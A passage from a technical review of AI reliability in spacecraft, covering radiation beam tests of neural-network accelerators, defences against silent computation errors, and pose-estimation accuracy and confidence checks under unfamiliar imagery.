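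The work stopped seven times, and a watchdog could have detected every stop. Restarting the program was enough in two cases, and four needed a reboot or a board reset. In the remaining case, the board repeatedly failed to boot under the beam and recovered only after the operators stopped the beam and switched the power off and on.

The network gave wrong answers in two blocks, and nothing that a satellite would normally monitor showed a problem. One block, at 40 MeV, contained three errors. In the other, at 58 MeV, the first 61 answers were right and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program was running, the log showed no related error, the memory test had passed and the power readings were normal.

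The 39 errors stopped after about 0.9 seconds only because the block ended and the scheduled reload began, so they might otherwise have continued for much longer. The reload may not have fixed the problem, since the next block failed to finish. A damaged value in the model or a stuck arithmetic circuit could explain a constant answer, but the reload should have cleared both. If the later failure had the same cause, the damage was somewhere the reload did not reach.

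How much a recovery step can repair depends on what it rewrites:

| Recovery step | What it restores | What it can leave corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | The program's own data | Operating system, accelerator, external memory |
| Reload the accelerator and model | Programmable logic, its memories and the model | Operating system, processor memory, other external memory |
| Reboot | Operating system and logic configuration | Persistent hardware faults |
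| Switch the power off and on | The most of any step | Permanent damage |

The board had no scrubbing. Memon and colleagues note that the scrubber available for this chip would have repaired the settings of the programmable logic but not the accelerator's working memory, the external memory or the software. They recommend mixing in test pictures with known answers and moving to a stronger recovery step only when a weaker one fails. They did not test either measure in their experiment.

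The experiment also cannot show which component caused the nine interruptions. All nine happened under a wide beam that covered the Zynq chip, the memory chip and more of the board, and none under a narrow beam aimed at the Zynq chip. This might suggest that the memory caused them, but every wide-beam run came after the narrow-beam runs, so the board had already absorbed more radiation, and the 58 MeV runs used only the wide beam. Only three interruptions happened at energies where both beams were used. If beam width made no difference, the chance that all three would fall in the wide beam is 1.6 percent on the main reading of the records, but as high as 46 percent on other readings.

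The team may also have missed some silent corruptions, because it has the answers from only 62 of the 92 blocks, and the losses were heaviest at the two energies where wrong answers occurred. Some interruptions may not have been due to radiation. One could have been an ordinary software crash, and a broken link to the laptop that recorded the data would have looked like a failure of the board. With one board and nine events, the test shows that long silent failures can happen, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

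The check was also coarse, because it compared only the winning class. Agiakatsikas and colleagues compared the output numbers themselves in an earlier neutron test of a similar system, which Memon and colleagues summarise. Of 5,985 runs, 89 crashed and 46 gave the wrong class. In another 2,886, the numbers changed but the class did not.

### NASA's test of the SAKURA-I accelerator

SAKURA-I is a low-power accelerator card from the company EdgeCortix. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test*, ran an object-detection network on it in a beam of 200 MeV protons at a Boston hospital. They compared its output on five photographs with the output before irradiation. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

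| Outcome | Runs out of 126 |
|---|---|
| No error | 17 |
| Brief change in the output, objects still correct | 67 |
| Brief wrong detection | 1 |
| Lasting change in the output, objects still correct | 5 |
| Lasting wrong detections | 3 |
| Lost communication or a frozen system | 33 |

Most errors were harmless and disappeared at the next inference. This fits the evidence from Lange and colleagues that most bit flips barely affect a network. But the beam was only about as wide as the main chip and didn't reach the card's external memory. Roffe and colleagues think the chip probably recovered because it fetched fresh model data from that memory for every inference. In orbit, radiation would reach the memory too, so errors might last longer.

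The lasting errors resemble the Zynq result. Reloading the model did not remove them. Only switching the host computer off and on, which also restarted the card, did. In the worst cases, the network reported objects at random places in the photographs, and the places changed from one inference to the next. It reported these objects with very high confidence, so a spacecraft that only discarded low-confidence answers would have accepted them.

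The counts are not failure rates for a mission. At its strongest, the beam delivered as many protons in six seconds as Trillium's five-year dose represents. The card suffered no destructive effect, but Roffe and colleagues say a true test of survival requires heavy ions.

### Survival and correct answers

*Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), Google's announcement of its results, called Trillium "surprisingly radiation-hard". The dose results support that description, but the announcement gives no rate for silent corruption. According to ECSS, manufacturers that advertise a part as "rad-hard" are also almost always referring to dose. Evidence that a chip survives radiation is not evidence that it computes correctly.

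The difference hardly matters for a cloud filter. Its network is wrong 11 percent of the time even on perfect hardware, so one silent corruption in 3.6 million inferences adds a negligible number of mistakes.

Silent corruption is a more serious problem during docking. At one frame per second, the 600-frame approach described earlier takes ten minutes, during which a Trillium chip would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of a silent corruption. The controller can tolerate a single corrupted frame, but the approach fails if the corruption lasts for 39 frames, as it did on the Zynq board. A team planning such a mission would therefore need to measure how long errors last as well as how often they begin. The Trillium test measured only how often they begin.

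## How can a neural network survive errors in its own computation?

Even a carefully screened chip will sometimes miscalculate, so the next layer of protection, robust algorithms, has to keep those errors from changing the network's output. Most errors vanish within the network without any added protection. Designers can add more protection by limiting the numbers a network may produce, checking its arithmetic, training it to tolerate errors or doing the calculation twice. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated bit flips, but beam tests suggest that real radiation often does more damage than the simplest simulations predict.

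### Why the location of an error matters

A 32-bit weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the digits. A weight of 0.5 is stored as 2^−1. Flipping its top exponent bit adds 128 to the power, which changes the weight to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Dennis and Pope (2025), in *A Framework for Developing Robust Machine Learning Models in Harsh Environments*, flipped each bit in a thousand numbers between −3 and 3. The top exponent bit caused the largest average error, and several other exponent bits did more damage than the sign bit.

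Satellites often run networks with 8-bit weights, which take less memory and allow faster calculation. Each weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, and a group of weights shares a scale that converts them to their real values. With a scale of 1/128, the computer stores 0.5 as 64. The worst single bit flip turns 64 into −64, which makes the weight −0.5. Converting weights to small whole numbers, called quantization, usually reduces accuracy slightly, but it prevents a bit flip in a weight from making it enormous.

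Flips in the top bits still do the most damage. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, found that the top two of the eight bits accounted for 87 percent of the damage from flips in their networks. They did not simulate faults in the shared scales. A scale is often a 32-bit number, so one flip there could distort a whole group of weights.

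An 8-bit accelerator needs more than 8 bits to hold the sum of many products. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline*, simulated such an accelerator and flipped bits in its registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the network's classification. The 32-bit accumulators, which hold the running sums, were the most vulnerable. In a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, up to about 25 percent of accumulator flips changed the classification.

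The choice of network made a large difference. With a convolutional network, a design meant for images, the worst figure for the same digits was about 2.5 percent, but a similar network that classified colour photographs reached 30 percent. Jonckers and colleagues think this is because it was less accurate to begin with, at 70.8 percent against 98.6. Errors can more easily change a network's answer when its confidence is low, so better training can make a network more tolerant of radiation.

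### How errors spread and disappear

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image, using the same weights at every position. One damaged weight can therefore change the layer's output across the whole image, whereas one damaged activation at first affects only nearby values. Later layers combine values from wider areas, so after several layers a local error may also spread across the whole image.

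Other steps remove errors, an effect engineers call masking. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If an error turns −3 into −40, ReLU outputs zero either way. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each small group, so an error in one of the other numbers has no effect unless it makes that number the largest. Rounding can also remove small errors.

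Classification adds a further margin for error because only the highest score determines the result. If a network scores a pixel 9 for cloud and 2 for clear sky, an error that lowers the 9 to 6 still leaves the pixel classified as cloud. A network that estimates the distance to another satellite has no such margin, because any error that reaches its output changes the estimate.

Masking explains much of what Lange and colleagues saw in their cloud-detection experiment. They trained three networks of the same design and flipped single bits 19,800 times, 50 at random for each combination of network, layer and type of bit. Sign flips reduced accuracy only in the first layers, and by less than the exponent flips described earlier. Flips in the digits occasionally improved accuracy. When the team simulated damage to the input images, scattered bright pixels did fairly little harm, while streaks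 and fixed-pattern noise did more.

Few earlier researchers had tested protection against such errors. Of the 63 papers in the survey, only three evaluated a method for making a network more robust to the hazards of space. Seven tested networks in orbit but had no radiation-free comparison, so good results did not show how much the radiation had affected the networks.

### Do simulated bit flips resemble real radiation?

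Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors to see what happens. The easiest method is to change a stored weight in software. This is fast enough to repeat thousands of times, and the researcher knows exactly what went wrong. A particle beam is more realistic because it reaches the whole chip, but researchers usually see only the final output. Simulations of the chip's circuits, like the one Jonckers and colleagues used, fall between these two methods. They are slow, so researchers tend to run them on small networks.

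Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, ran several networks on graphics processors in neutron beams, then injected faults into YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images. Single-bit injection underestimated how often YOLOv3 missed objects. More realistic simulations gave a miss rate 8.66 times higher than single-bit injection did, close to the beam result.

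The difference arises because a graphics processor runs calculations in groups of 32 that share control circuits, so one particle can corrupt all 32 results. Simulations that replaced a whole group of values with random numbers or zeros gave results similar to those from the beam. Error-correcting memory cut the total number of errors about tenfold but did not reduce the number that changed what the network detected, because those errors came from circuits it did not protect.

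In Google's TPUs, by contrast, faults corrupt rectangular regions of a layer's output. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) found this in *Thinking Inside the Box* by exposing the chips to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, with a total exposure equal to more than 1,000 years of a space mission. A likely reason for the rectangular pattern is that a TPU multiplies matrices in a grid of small calculators that pass numbers to their neighbours, so a fault at one point can affect many results downstream.

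The team then built TPU-FI, a program that injects these rectangular errors. *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection* (2025), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, explains that TPU-FI adds the fault patterns from beam tests to TensorFlow, a common software library for neural networks. Its predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. If it predicted 100 failures in a given period, a typical beam result would be between about 60 and 170. That is accurate enough to compare two designs with very different failure rates, but not to show that a mission narrowly meets a strict limit. Coelho and colleagues tuned the injector to TPUs, so another type of chip would need its own beam test.

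They used it to inject six million faults, far more than any beam test could supply. Convolutional layers and fully connected layers (where every output depends on every input) were the most vulnerable. The path an error took through a network also depended on the network's input, especially in attention-based models, the family that includes most language models. A test with only a few images, such as the Zynq test described earlier, which used ten, could therefore miss the dangerous cases.

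Single-flip studies are still useful because they measure the effect of a flipped bit in a stored weight, which is a real event. But they don't show what happens when a particle hits the circuits that do the arithmetic. Most of the silent corruptions in Google's Trillium test came from the chip's logic and small internal memory, so the finding that most weight flips are harmless is little evidence that those corruptions are harmless too. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) also argues that studying faults at only one level doesn't show how a hardware event becomes a system failure. Newer fault injectors such as *ENFOR-SA* (2026) therefore combine several levels.

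Even for stored weights, the pattern of flips matters. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, built an emulator that reproduces radiation's effects on a computer's memory, including clusters of neighbouring flips from one particle. They flipped 100 bits of an image classifier in three ways:

| How the 100 bits were chosen | Loss of accuracy |
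|---|---|
| At random in the model, ignoring its layout in memory | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| As separate radiation flips in the running program's memory | 31% to 56% |
| As a realistic mixture of separate and clustered flips | 48% to 96% |

In a later experiment, 500 realistic bit flips ruined the same classifier in only 10 to 20 percent of trials, so the large losses must be unusually bad cases. Even so, the usual method of testing with random flips could make a fragile network look safe.

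It is also unclear how many flips a network must survive at once. Lange and colleagues flipped one bit at a time because the engineers who advised them considered hundreds of flips unlikely. Wang and colleagues cite measurements from the Jason-2 satellite that imply more than 150 flips a day in 40 megabytes of memory. At a low-orbit rate given in Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), *Safe-NEureka*, the same amount of memory would have about one flip every six days. The thousandfold difference probably reflects different memory chips and orbits. A team therefore needs data for its own memory before choosing a defence. It also has to decide how often to reload the weights from a clean copy, because flips accumulate between reloads.

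### Limiting the size of activations

The defence with the lowest overhead targets the enormous numbers that exponent flips produce. Before launch, engineers run the trained network on many ordinary images and record the largest activation in each layer. In orbit, the software replaces anything above that limit. Ranger lowers the value to the limit, while other versions set it to zero. If a layer's activations never exceeded 12 in the trials, a corrupted value of 10^30 would become 12 or 0, and later layers might mask the remaining error.

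This needs hardly any extra computation. Dennis and Pope went further and changed the activation function itself. In simulated tests on satellite images of ships, their two new functions reduced error by up to 40 percent compared with ReLU. An alternative pooling layer reduced it by 16 percent.

An activation limit can't stop an error that stays below it. If 3 becomes 9 in a layer with a limit of 12, the wrong value passes. A limit can also do harm when an unusual but real scene produces a correct activation higher than any in the trials.

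Limits add little to a network that already uses 8-bit numbers, because quantization has removed most of the extreme values. Ma and Bloom tested two kinds of limit on 8-bit networks that estimate quantities, and the limits removed only 1 or 2 percent of the extra error from bit flips. Networks that estimate quantities depend on the exact size of their activations, so a docking camera's distance estimate would probably gain less from limits than a 32-bit cloud classifier would.

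### Checking the arithmetic

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A checksum can test a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose table A holds activations and table B holds weights:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. The computer can also calculate these sums without using the result. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying those sums by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The sums match, so the multiplication passes the check.

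Suppose radiation flips two neighbouring bits in the result and turns 43 into 75. The first column then adds up to 94 instead of 62, which reveals an error. The second row adds up to 125 instead of 93, so the error must be where that row meets the first column. Both sums are 32 too high, so subtracting 32 from 75 restores the 43.

The check adds little to the computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications. Predicting the column sums takes a million more, or 0.1 percent, plus some additions.

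This check's main weakness is that it tests the multiplication but not its inputs. Suppose a bit flip changes the weight 5 to 13 before the computer calculates the checksum. The result is then [[27, 22], [67, 50]], whose first column adds up to 94. The predicted sum is 4 × 13 + 6 × 7, which is also 94, so the check doesn't detect the error.

Engineers can close this gap by adding up the rows of B on the ground, while the weights are known to be correct, and storing the totals, 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these totals gives the expected row sums of the product, 41 and 93. With the damaged weight, the row sums are 49 and 117, and the mismatch reveals the error. The stored totals need protection too, because a bit flip in them would cause a false alarm.

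The check can still miss some errors. Two errors in the same column can cancel out, for instance if one adds 32 and the other subtracts 32. Calculations with decimals involve rounding, so the two sums can differ slightly even when there is no fault. Engineers have to allow for this difference, and the check misses any error smaller than the amount they allow. It also doesn't cover steps outside the multiplication, such as pooling. A rectangular error like those in the TPU beam test would usually disturb the sums and be detected, but with several wrong numbers in each affected row and column, the sums would not be enough to correct them.

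In an earlier beam test that Dennis and Pope summarise, checksums corrected 60 percent of silent corruptions on one graphics processor and 50 percent on another. Researchers could not add checksums to networks that relied on NVIDIA's closed software library, because they could not change its multiplication code. A team that wants to use checksums therefore has to confirm that its software allows them before choosing a chip.

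### Protecting the most sensitive parts

If only some parts of a network are sensitive, designers can save power and money by protecting just those parts. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm’s Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) finds that duplicating a few of the chip's blocks and hardening storage cells in others would meet ASIL-D, the strictest safety level for car electronics. This would make the accelerator 38 percent larger, whereas duplicating all of it would at least double its size. However, radiation is much stronger in orbit than on the road.

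The difficulty is finding the sensitive parts. Lange and colleagues found them in the first and last layers. Haser and Förstner had earlier flipped hundreds of bits in networks for handwritten digits and found that later layers were more sensitive than early ones. Wang and colleagues flipped the bits of running networks one by one and found the sensitive bits mostly in the first few layers, with some in the middle. These results come from different networks and methods and don't give a general rule, so a team has to measure its own network, and do so again after an update.

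Wang and colleagues designed a method called RedNet around this uneven sensitivity. An error in an early layer passes through every later layer and may grow in each one. RedNet limits this growth in two ways, though it changes the whole network rather than shielding only a few layers.

A neural network can limit the effect of errors in its computation by replacing ReLU with a function called LogClip. LogClip outputs log(x + 1) for an input x between zero and a limit, and zero for any other input. With natural logarithms, an input of 3 gives about 1.4 and an input of 30 gives about 3.4, so an error that turns 3 into 30 makes the output only about two and a half times too large. If an error pushes the input past the limit, the output is zero.

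RedNet also adds small classifiers partway through the network. If one classifier's confidence is high enough, the network stops there and uses its answer, so errors in later layers cannot affect the result.

The emulator tests covered 8-bit versions of four image classifiers and one object detector, with 500 trials for each task. With 500 flipped bits, at least one unprotected classifier lost 10 percent or more of its accuracy in over a fifth of trials. RedNet reduced such failures to zero. The object detector's lowest accuracy score was 72.6 with RedNet and 60.6 without it.

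RedNet can even save time, because easy images leave the network early. On a ground copy of the computer that flies on the Chaohu-1 radar satellite, a strict confidence threshold of 0.99 raised one classifier's throughput by 8.4 percent without reducing its accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raised throughput by almost 30 percent, but accuracy fell from 94 to 79.4 percent. The main drawback is that engineers have to retrain the network.

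The early exits are also a possible weakness, because they rely on the network's confidence. In NASA's test of the SAKURA-I card, radiation made a network detect nonexistent objects with very high confidence. An early classifier with the same problem would end the calculation with a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues did not test RedNet in a radiation beam, and their emulator flips bits in memory, not in the arithmetic circuits.

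### Training for damage and repairing it

Another approach is fault-aware training, which repeatedly corrupts some of the network's inputs or weights during training and compares the resulting answer with the undamaged one. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, so the network depends less on any single number. This requires extra training on the ground but nothing extra in orbit. It helps most if the simulated damage resembles the real damage, although Ma and Bloom found that the match need not be exact. They trained with blocks of zeros and reversed signs, and training instead with the same kind of flips they used for testing changed the result by only about 3 percent on average.

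Ma and Bloom combine this training with repairs while the network is running. During training, they push each row of weights towards a mixture of 32 fixed wave patterns. A row of 200 such weights contains a lot of repetition, so most of them together can predict the rest, much as the points on a smooth curve can predict a missing one. The repair then works as follows:

1. The computer rebuilds the row from the 32 patterns and compares it with the stored row.
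2. If one weight differs sharply from its rebuilt value and stands out from the others, the computer marks it as damaged.
3. It rebuilds the row again without the marked weight, so the error does not distort the repair.
4. It replaces the marked weight with the rebuilt value.

The same procedure repairs activations. Ma and Bloom compared it with other defences on six tasks, such as estimating the remaining life of a jet engine. The table gives the extra error caused by bit flips, as a fraction of the extra error in an unprotected network. Each figure is the median of the six tasks:

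| Protection | Up to 1 bit in 100 corrupted | Up to every bit corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Activation limits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Approximate version of RedNet | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Error-correcting code on the top bit only | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Error-correcting code on all bits | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Fault-aware training and self-healing | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Ordinary error correction works better than self-healing when damage is light, because most words then contain at most one wrong bit. Protecting only the top bit of each weight gives much of the benefit with 2 percent more storage instead of 12.5 percent. When damage is heavy and several bits in a word are wrong at once, self-healing works better. The repairs account for only part of that gain, since switching them off in the same trained networks raised the extra error by about 30 percent.

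For most satellites in low orbit, the light-damage column matters more. At one flip per million bits per day, the rate Ma and Bloom use for low orbit, corrupting one bit in 100 would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A satellite that reloads its weights every day would stay far below that level. But for a severe solar storm, Tedeschi and colleagues cite a peak rate of one flip per 100 bits per day in geostationary orbit, which would do the same damage in a day.

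Self-healing takes about 2 to 2.5 times the usual arithmetic if the computer repairs the weights once every 256 inferences, and about 130 times if it repairs them before every inference. The special training raised the error of undamaged networks by 0.3 percent on the median task and by 11.8 percent on the worst. The repair rarely detects bit flips below the top bit, and at the chosen setting it flags about 9 percent of healthy rows as damaged.

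Its performance in a satellite's vision system is uncertain. The test networks had only 18,000 to 70,000 weights and processed short lists of numbers instead of images. The simulated faults changed only stored values, not the calculation itself.

### Repeating the calculation when it matters

A more direct defence is to calculate the answer more than once. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and combines their answers. *Using ensemble learning to improve radiation tolerance of CNNs in space applications* proposes this for convolutional networks. Each network has its own weights, so a damaged weight affects only one of them.

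An ensemble that averages its networks' outputs can fail because of one bad member. Suppose three networks estimate the distance to a satellite as 19.8 metres, 20.1 metres and, after a bit flip, 5 million metres. The average is about 1.7 million metres, but the middle value is 20.1 metres. Three networks of equal size also need three times the computation of one, and if they share a chip, a fault in its control circuits could affect all of them.

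Safe-NEureka, the accelerator that Tedeschi and colleagues designed for satellites, can turn duplication on and off. Its 16 calculating units are split into two halves, which work on different parts of the image in performance mode. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same calculation one clock cycle apart, so a brief disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. The chip compares the results before writing them to memory and repeats that part of the calculation if they differ. In both modes, error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory, and the chip takes a majority vote of three copies of its small controller.

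The team simulated the chip's circuits and injected 100,000 random faults, one per run, for each type of layer and design. The unprotected accelerator wrote a wrong result in 6.5 to 7.6 percent of runs. Redundancy mode reduced this by about 96 percent, to between 0.20 and 0.25 percent. Whenever the two halves disagreed, repeating the calculation corrected the error. Most of the remaining failures began in the voting or error-correction circuits. The simulations tested single faults in a design that is ready for manufacture, so a beam test of a finished chip could still reveal other failures.

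The added circuits make the accelerator 15 percent larger. On a typical layer, performance mode is about 5 percent slower than the original design and 11 percent less energy-efficient. Redundancy mode cuts throughput by 48 percent and energy efficiency by 53 percent. A satellite could therefore filter clouds in performance mode for months and switch to redundancy mode for a ten-minute docking approach.

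Repeating only the affected part also keeps recovery fast. In a simulated workload, this method lost half its speed at a million faults per second, while restarting the whole job in software lost half its speed at only 2,000. A permanently damaged circuit is harder to handle, because the two halves may keep disagreeing no matter how often they repeat the work. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) addresses lasting faults with RePAIR, an accelerator that can test its own calculating units while in use.

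Comparing the halves also misses any wrong weight that gets past the error-correcting code, because both halves receive their weights from the same stream and calculate the same wrong result. Checksums made on the ground from the correct weights would catch this error. A docking system could check its weights against them just before the approach, while there is still time to reload the model.

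## How can the model handle inputs unlike its training data?

Protections against miscalculation do not help when a network misclassifies an image unlike those in its training data. Developers can train on more varied images, so fewer are unfamiliar, and add checks that warn when an answer is unreliable. Accuracy on realistic images has improved greatly, but the checks can miss the least reliable answers.

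Much of the evidence comes from pose estimation, working out another spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. A satellite needs this to dock with a target that sends no helpful signals. In many of the most accurate methods, a network finds known points on the target, such as panel corners, and a geometric calculation then finds the pose that would put those points where they appear in the image. If the network misplaces the points, the pose will be wrong.

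### Why images in orbit look different

Space has no air to scatter sunlight, so shadows are almost black. Sunlit metal can saturate the camera, meaning pixels reach their maximum value and lose all detail.

The camera also changes during a mission. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) reports that hot pixels, the bright spots left by radiation, grow brighter with longer exposures. During a landing, thrusters kick up dust that sticks to the lens.

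Temperature can change the camera's focal length. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites images from the Mercury probe MESSENGER that show this effect. If the focal length is 1 percent longer than the software assumes, a target 10 metres away looks 1 percent larger and seems about 10 centimetres closer than it is. Engineers can correct a known change like this and mask known bad pixels, but they can't recover detail lost in a saturated area.

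Photographs of the target in orbit are also scarce, often proprietary and seldom accompanied by an accurate record of the true pose, as *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* (2025) notes. Most training images are therefore synthetic, drawn by a computer from a 3D model.

### How much accuracy do realistic images cost?

SPEED+, a benchmark from Stanford University and the European Space Agency, measures how much accuracy a model loses on images unlike its training data. It contains about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a physical replica. The photographs show the replica under two kinds of lighting: 6,740 use soft light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the other 2,791 use a lamp that imitates direct sunlight.

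Tests on synthetic images can be misleading. In a 2019 competition that used an earlier version of the benchmark, the ten best entries had errors 2.7 to 40 times larger on photographs than on synthetic images, according to figures in Dolgov (2026), *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*. The competition ranked entries on synthetic images, and the winner, whose error increased 40-fold, would have come third on the photographs.

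Dolgov trained a deliberately simple estimator on synthetic images alone. Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, also used only synthetic images of Tango, but started from a network with 840 million weights that had already learned from a large collection of ordinary images. The table gives average orientation errors on SPEED+:

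| Estimator | Synthetic images | Photographs, soft light | Photographs, direct light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 126° | 126° | 126° |
| Dolgov's simple estimator | 18° | 67° | 88° |
| Winners of the 2021 competition | – | 3.19° | 2.73° |
| EagerNet (2023) | – | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| Church and Nikolian's best result | – | 1.17° | 1.56° |

The best systems now make small errors on average, but they still occasionally fail. Church and Nikolian's best system got the orientation wrong by more than 30° in 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often by mistaking the nearly symmetrical Tango for its mirror image. Many of those 13 photographs were almost black or full of glare. All three of their separately trained networks failed on one photograph in each kind of light, so a majority vote would not have corrected those errors.

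The test was also easier than a mission because each photograph was already cropped around the satellite, whose exact shape the network had learned in training. The best result required 12 passes through the network per image, which took about 1.5 seconds on a small commercial computer drawing 32 watts. Church and Nikolian have not tested that computer under radiation.

### Defining the conditions and varying the training data

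Developers need to decide which conditions the training images should cover, starting from the operational design domain. For a docking camera, this domain might include distances of 2 to 10 metres, a range of sun angles and a maximum number of hot pixels. ECSS recommends checking the training and test data against the domain, including its worst cases. It also suggests testing with the extra noise expected as a sensor ages.

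Conditions occur in combination, so covering each one separately is not enough. Dividing five conditions into ten ranges each gives 100,000 combinations, more than the number of synthetic images in SPEED+. The list may also omit some conditions, such as the reflection from a torn sheet of insulation.

Augmentation alters training images at random to make them more varied, which helps if the variety resembles that found in orbit. Dolgov changed brightness and contrast, added blur, noise and soft patches of glare, and erased small areas. In soft light, this reduced the average error from 67° to 57°. In direct light, the error changed no more than it did between repeated training runs. Dolgov explains that the alterations imitated gentle changes in lighting, but not the sharp highlights, hard shadows and saturated pixels that direct sunlight causes.

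Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay had more success in direct light in *DOPER* (2026). They added 10,000 synthetic images with new poses, backgrounds, lighting directions and lens flare, which cut a combined score for position and orientation error from 0.202 to 0.103. They then let the network adapt to the test photographs without the true poses, and the score fell to 0.058. A mission could do this only after collecting representative photographs.

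A spacecraft might collect photographs and retrain its model on them in orbit. In 2024, ECSS considered this unlikely in the near future, partly because nobody would be there to label the images and a broken sensor could bias the training. *Learning in Orbit* (Rowen and Chung, 2026) has since reported training a network for thermal images on board a small satellite.

### Can confidence estimates be trusted?

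A pose estimate is more useful if it comes with a reliable margin of error. Conformal prediction is a way to calculate one for any trained network:

1. Developers run the network on labelled images that it did not see in training.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the value that 90 percent of them do not exceed.
3. In operation, the software uses that value as the margin around every new estimate.

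The margin will contain the true answer about 90 percent of the time, no matter how the network works, as long as the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

Dolgov calibrated the margins on synthetic images, where they achieved the intended coverage. On photographs taken in direct light, margins meant to cover 90 percent of orientation errors covered only 9 to 15 percent. For the version trained without augmentation, restoring 90 percent coverage would have required widening the margin from about 30° to 160°, which includes 78 percent of all possible orientations.

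A more accurate network reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) drew a circle around each point the network found on the target and kept every pose that would put all the points inside their circles. Sometimes no pose fits, which serves as a warning. The dangerous case is when some poses fit but the true pose is not among them.

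They then repaired the calibration with an image-translation network, which gave synthetic images the look of the photographs without moving the satellite, so the known poses still applied. These are the results for direct light:

| Promised coverage | Calibration images | True pose included | No pose fits, so a warning | True pose left out, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
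| 90% | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 80% | Synthetic | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 80% | Translated | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

The repair makes the pose less precise. In example images at the 90 percent setting, the radius of the typical circle grew from about 11 pixels to about 100. The translation network learned from unlabelled photographs taken in the same laboratory lighting as the test. Chenni and colleagues point out that coverage could fall again in conditions missing from those photographs, and that there is no formal guarantee for other targets or lighting.

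### How strict should a warning be?

Even when a confidence score doesn't give the true probability that an answer is correct, it can still rank images well, with most of the wrong answers near the bottom. The software can withhold every answer that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers.

Church and Nikolian measured this trade-off on a smaller network with 300 million weights. Its typical confidence was about 0.9 on correct photographs and 0.4 on those where the orientation was wrong by more than 30°. Their percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

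| Least confident photographs withheld | Large errors caught | Large errors missed | Other photographs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| 2% | 34 | 8 | 157 |
| 10% | 42 | 0 | 911 |

Catching the last eight errors means rejecting about 750 more photographs that had no large error. That may be worthwhile if one wrong pose estimate could cause a collision and the spacecraft can manage without the rejected measurements for a while. It is not worthwhile if many images in a row are rejected, as might happen during glare, and the spacecraft goes too long without a measurement.

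The larger network's confidence scores separated its wrong answers from its right ones more reliably, and withholding only the least confident 2 percent of its answers removed every error. Church and Nikolian worked out these percentages after seeing the results, so a threshold set before a mission might do worse. NASA's SAKURA-I test showed that confidence is also a poor defence against errors caused by radiation.

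### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input is from the training data instead of relying on the network's confidence in its answer. A simple version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for features that vary together. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and an average contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If the two vary independently, an image that is 20 above average only in brightness has a distance of 4, while one that is 20 above average only in contrast has a distance of 1. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) applies this distance to written commands so that the software can flag unfamiliar ones, such as an instruction to collide with the target.

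Another method is to predict what the camera should see and compare that with the actual image. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) tests a network that predicts the view during an approach. Its training data included no second vehicle docked at the destination. In 20 approaches with such a vehicle and 25 without, a single threshold classified 44 of the 45 correctly (98 percent). With so few approaches, the true error rate could still be about 10 percent.

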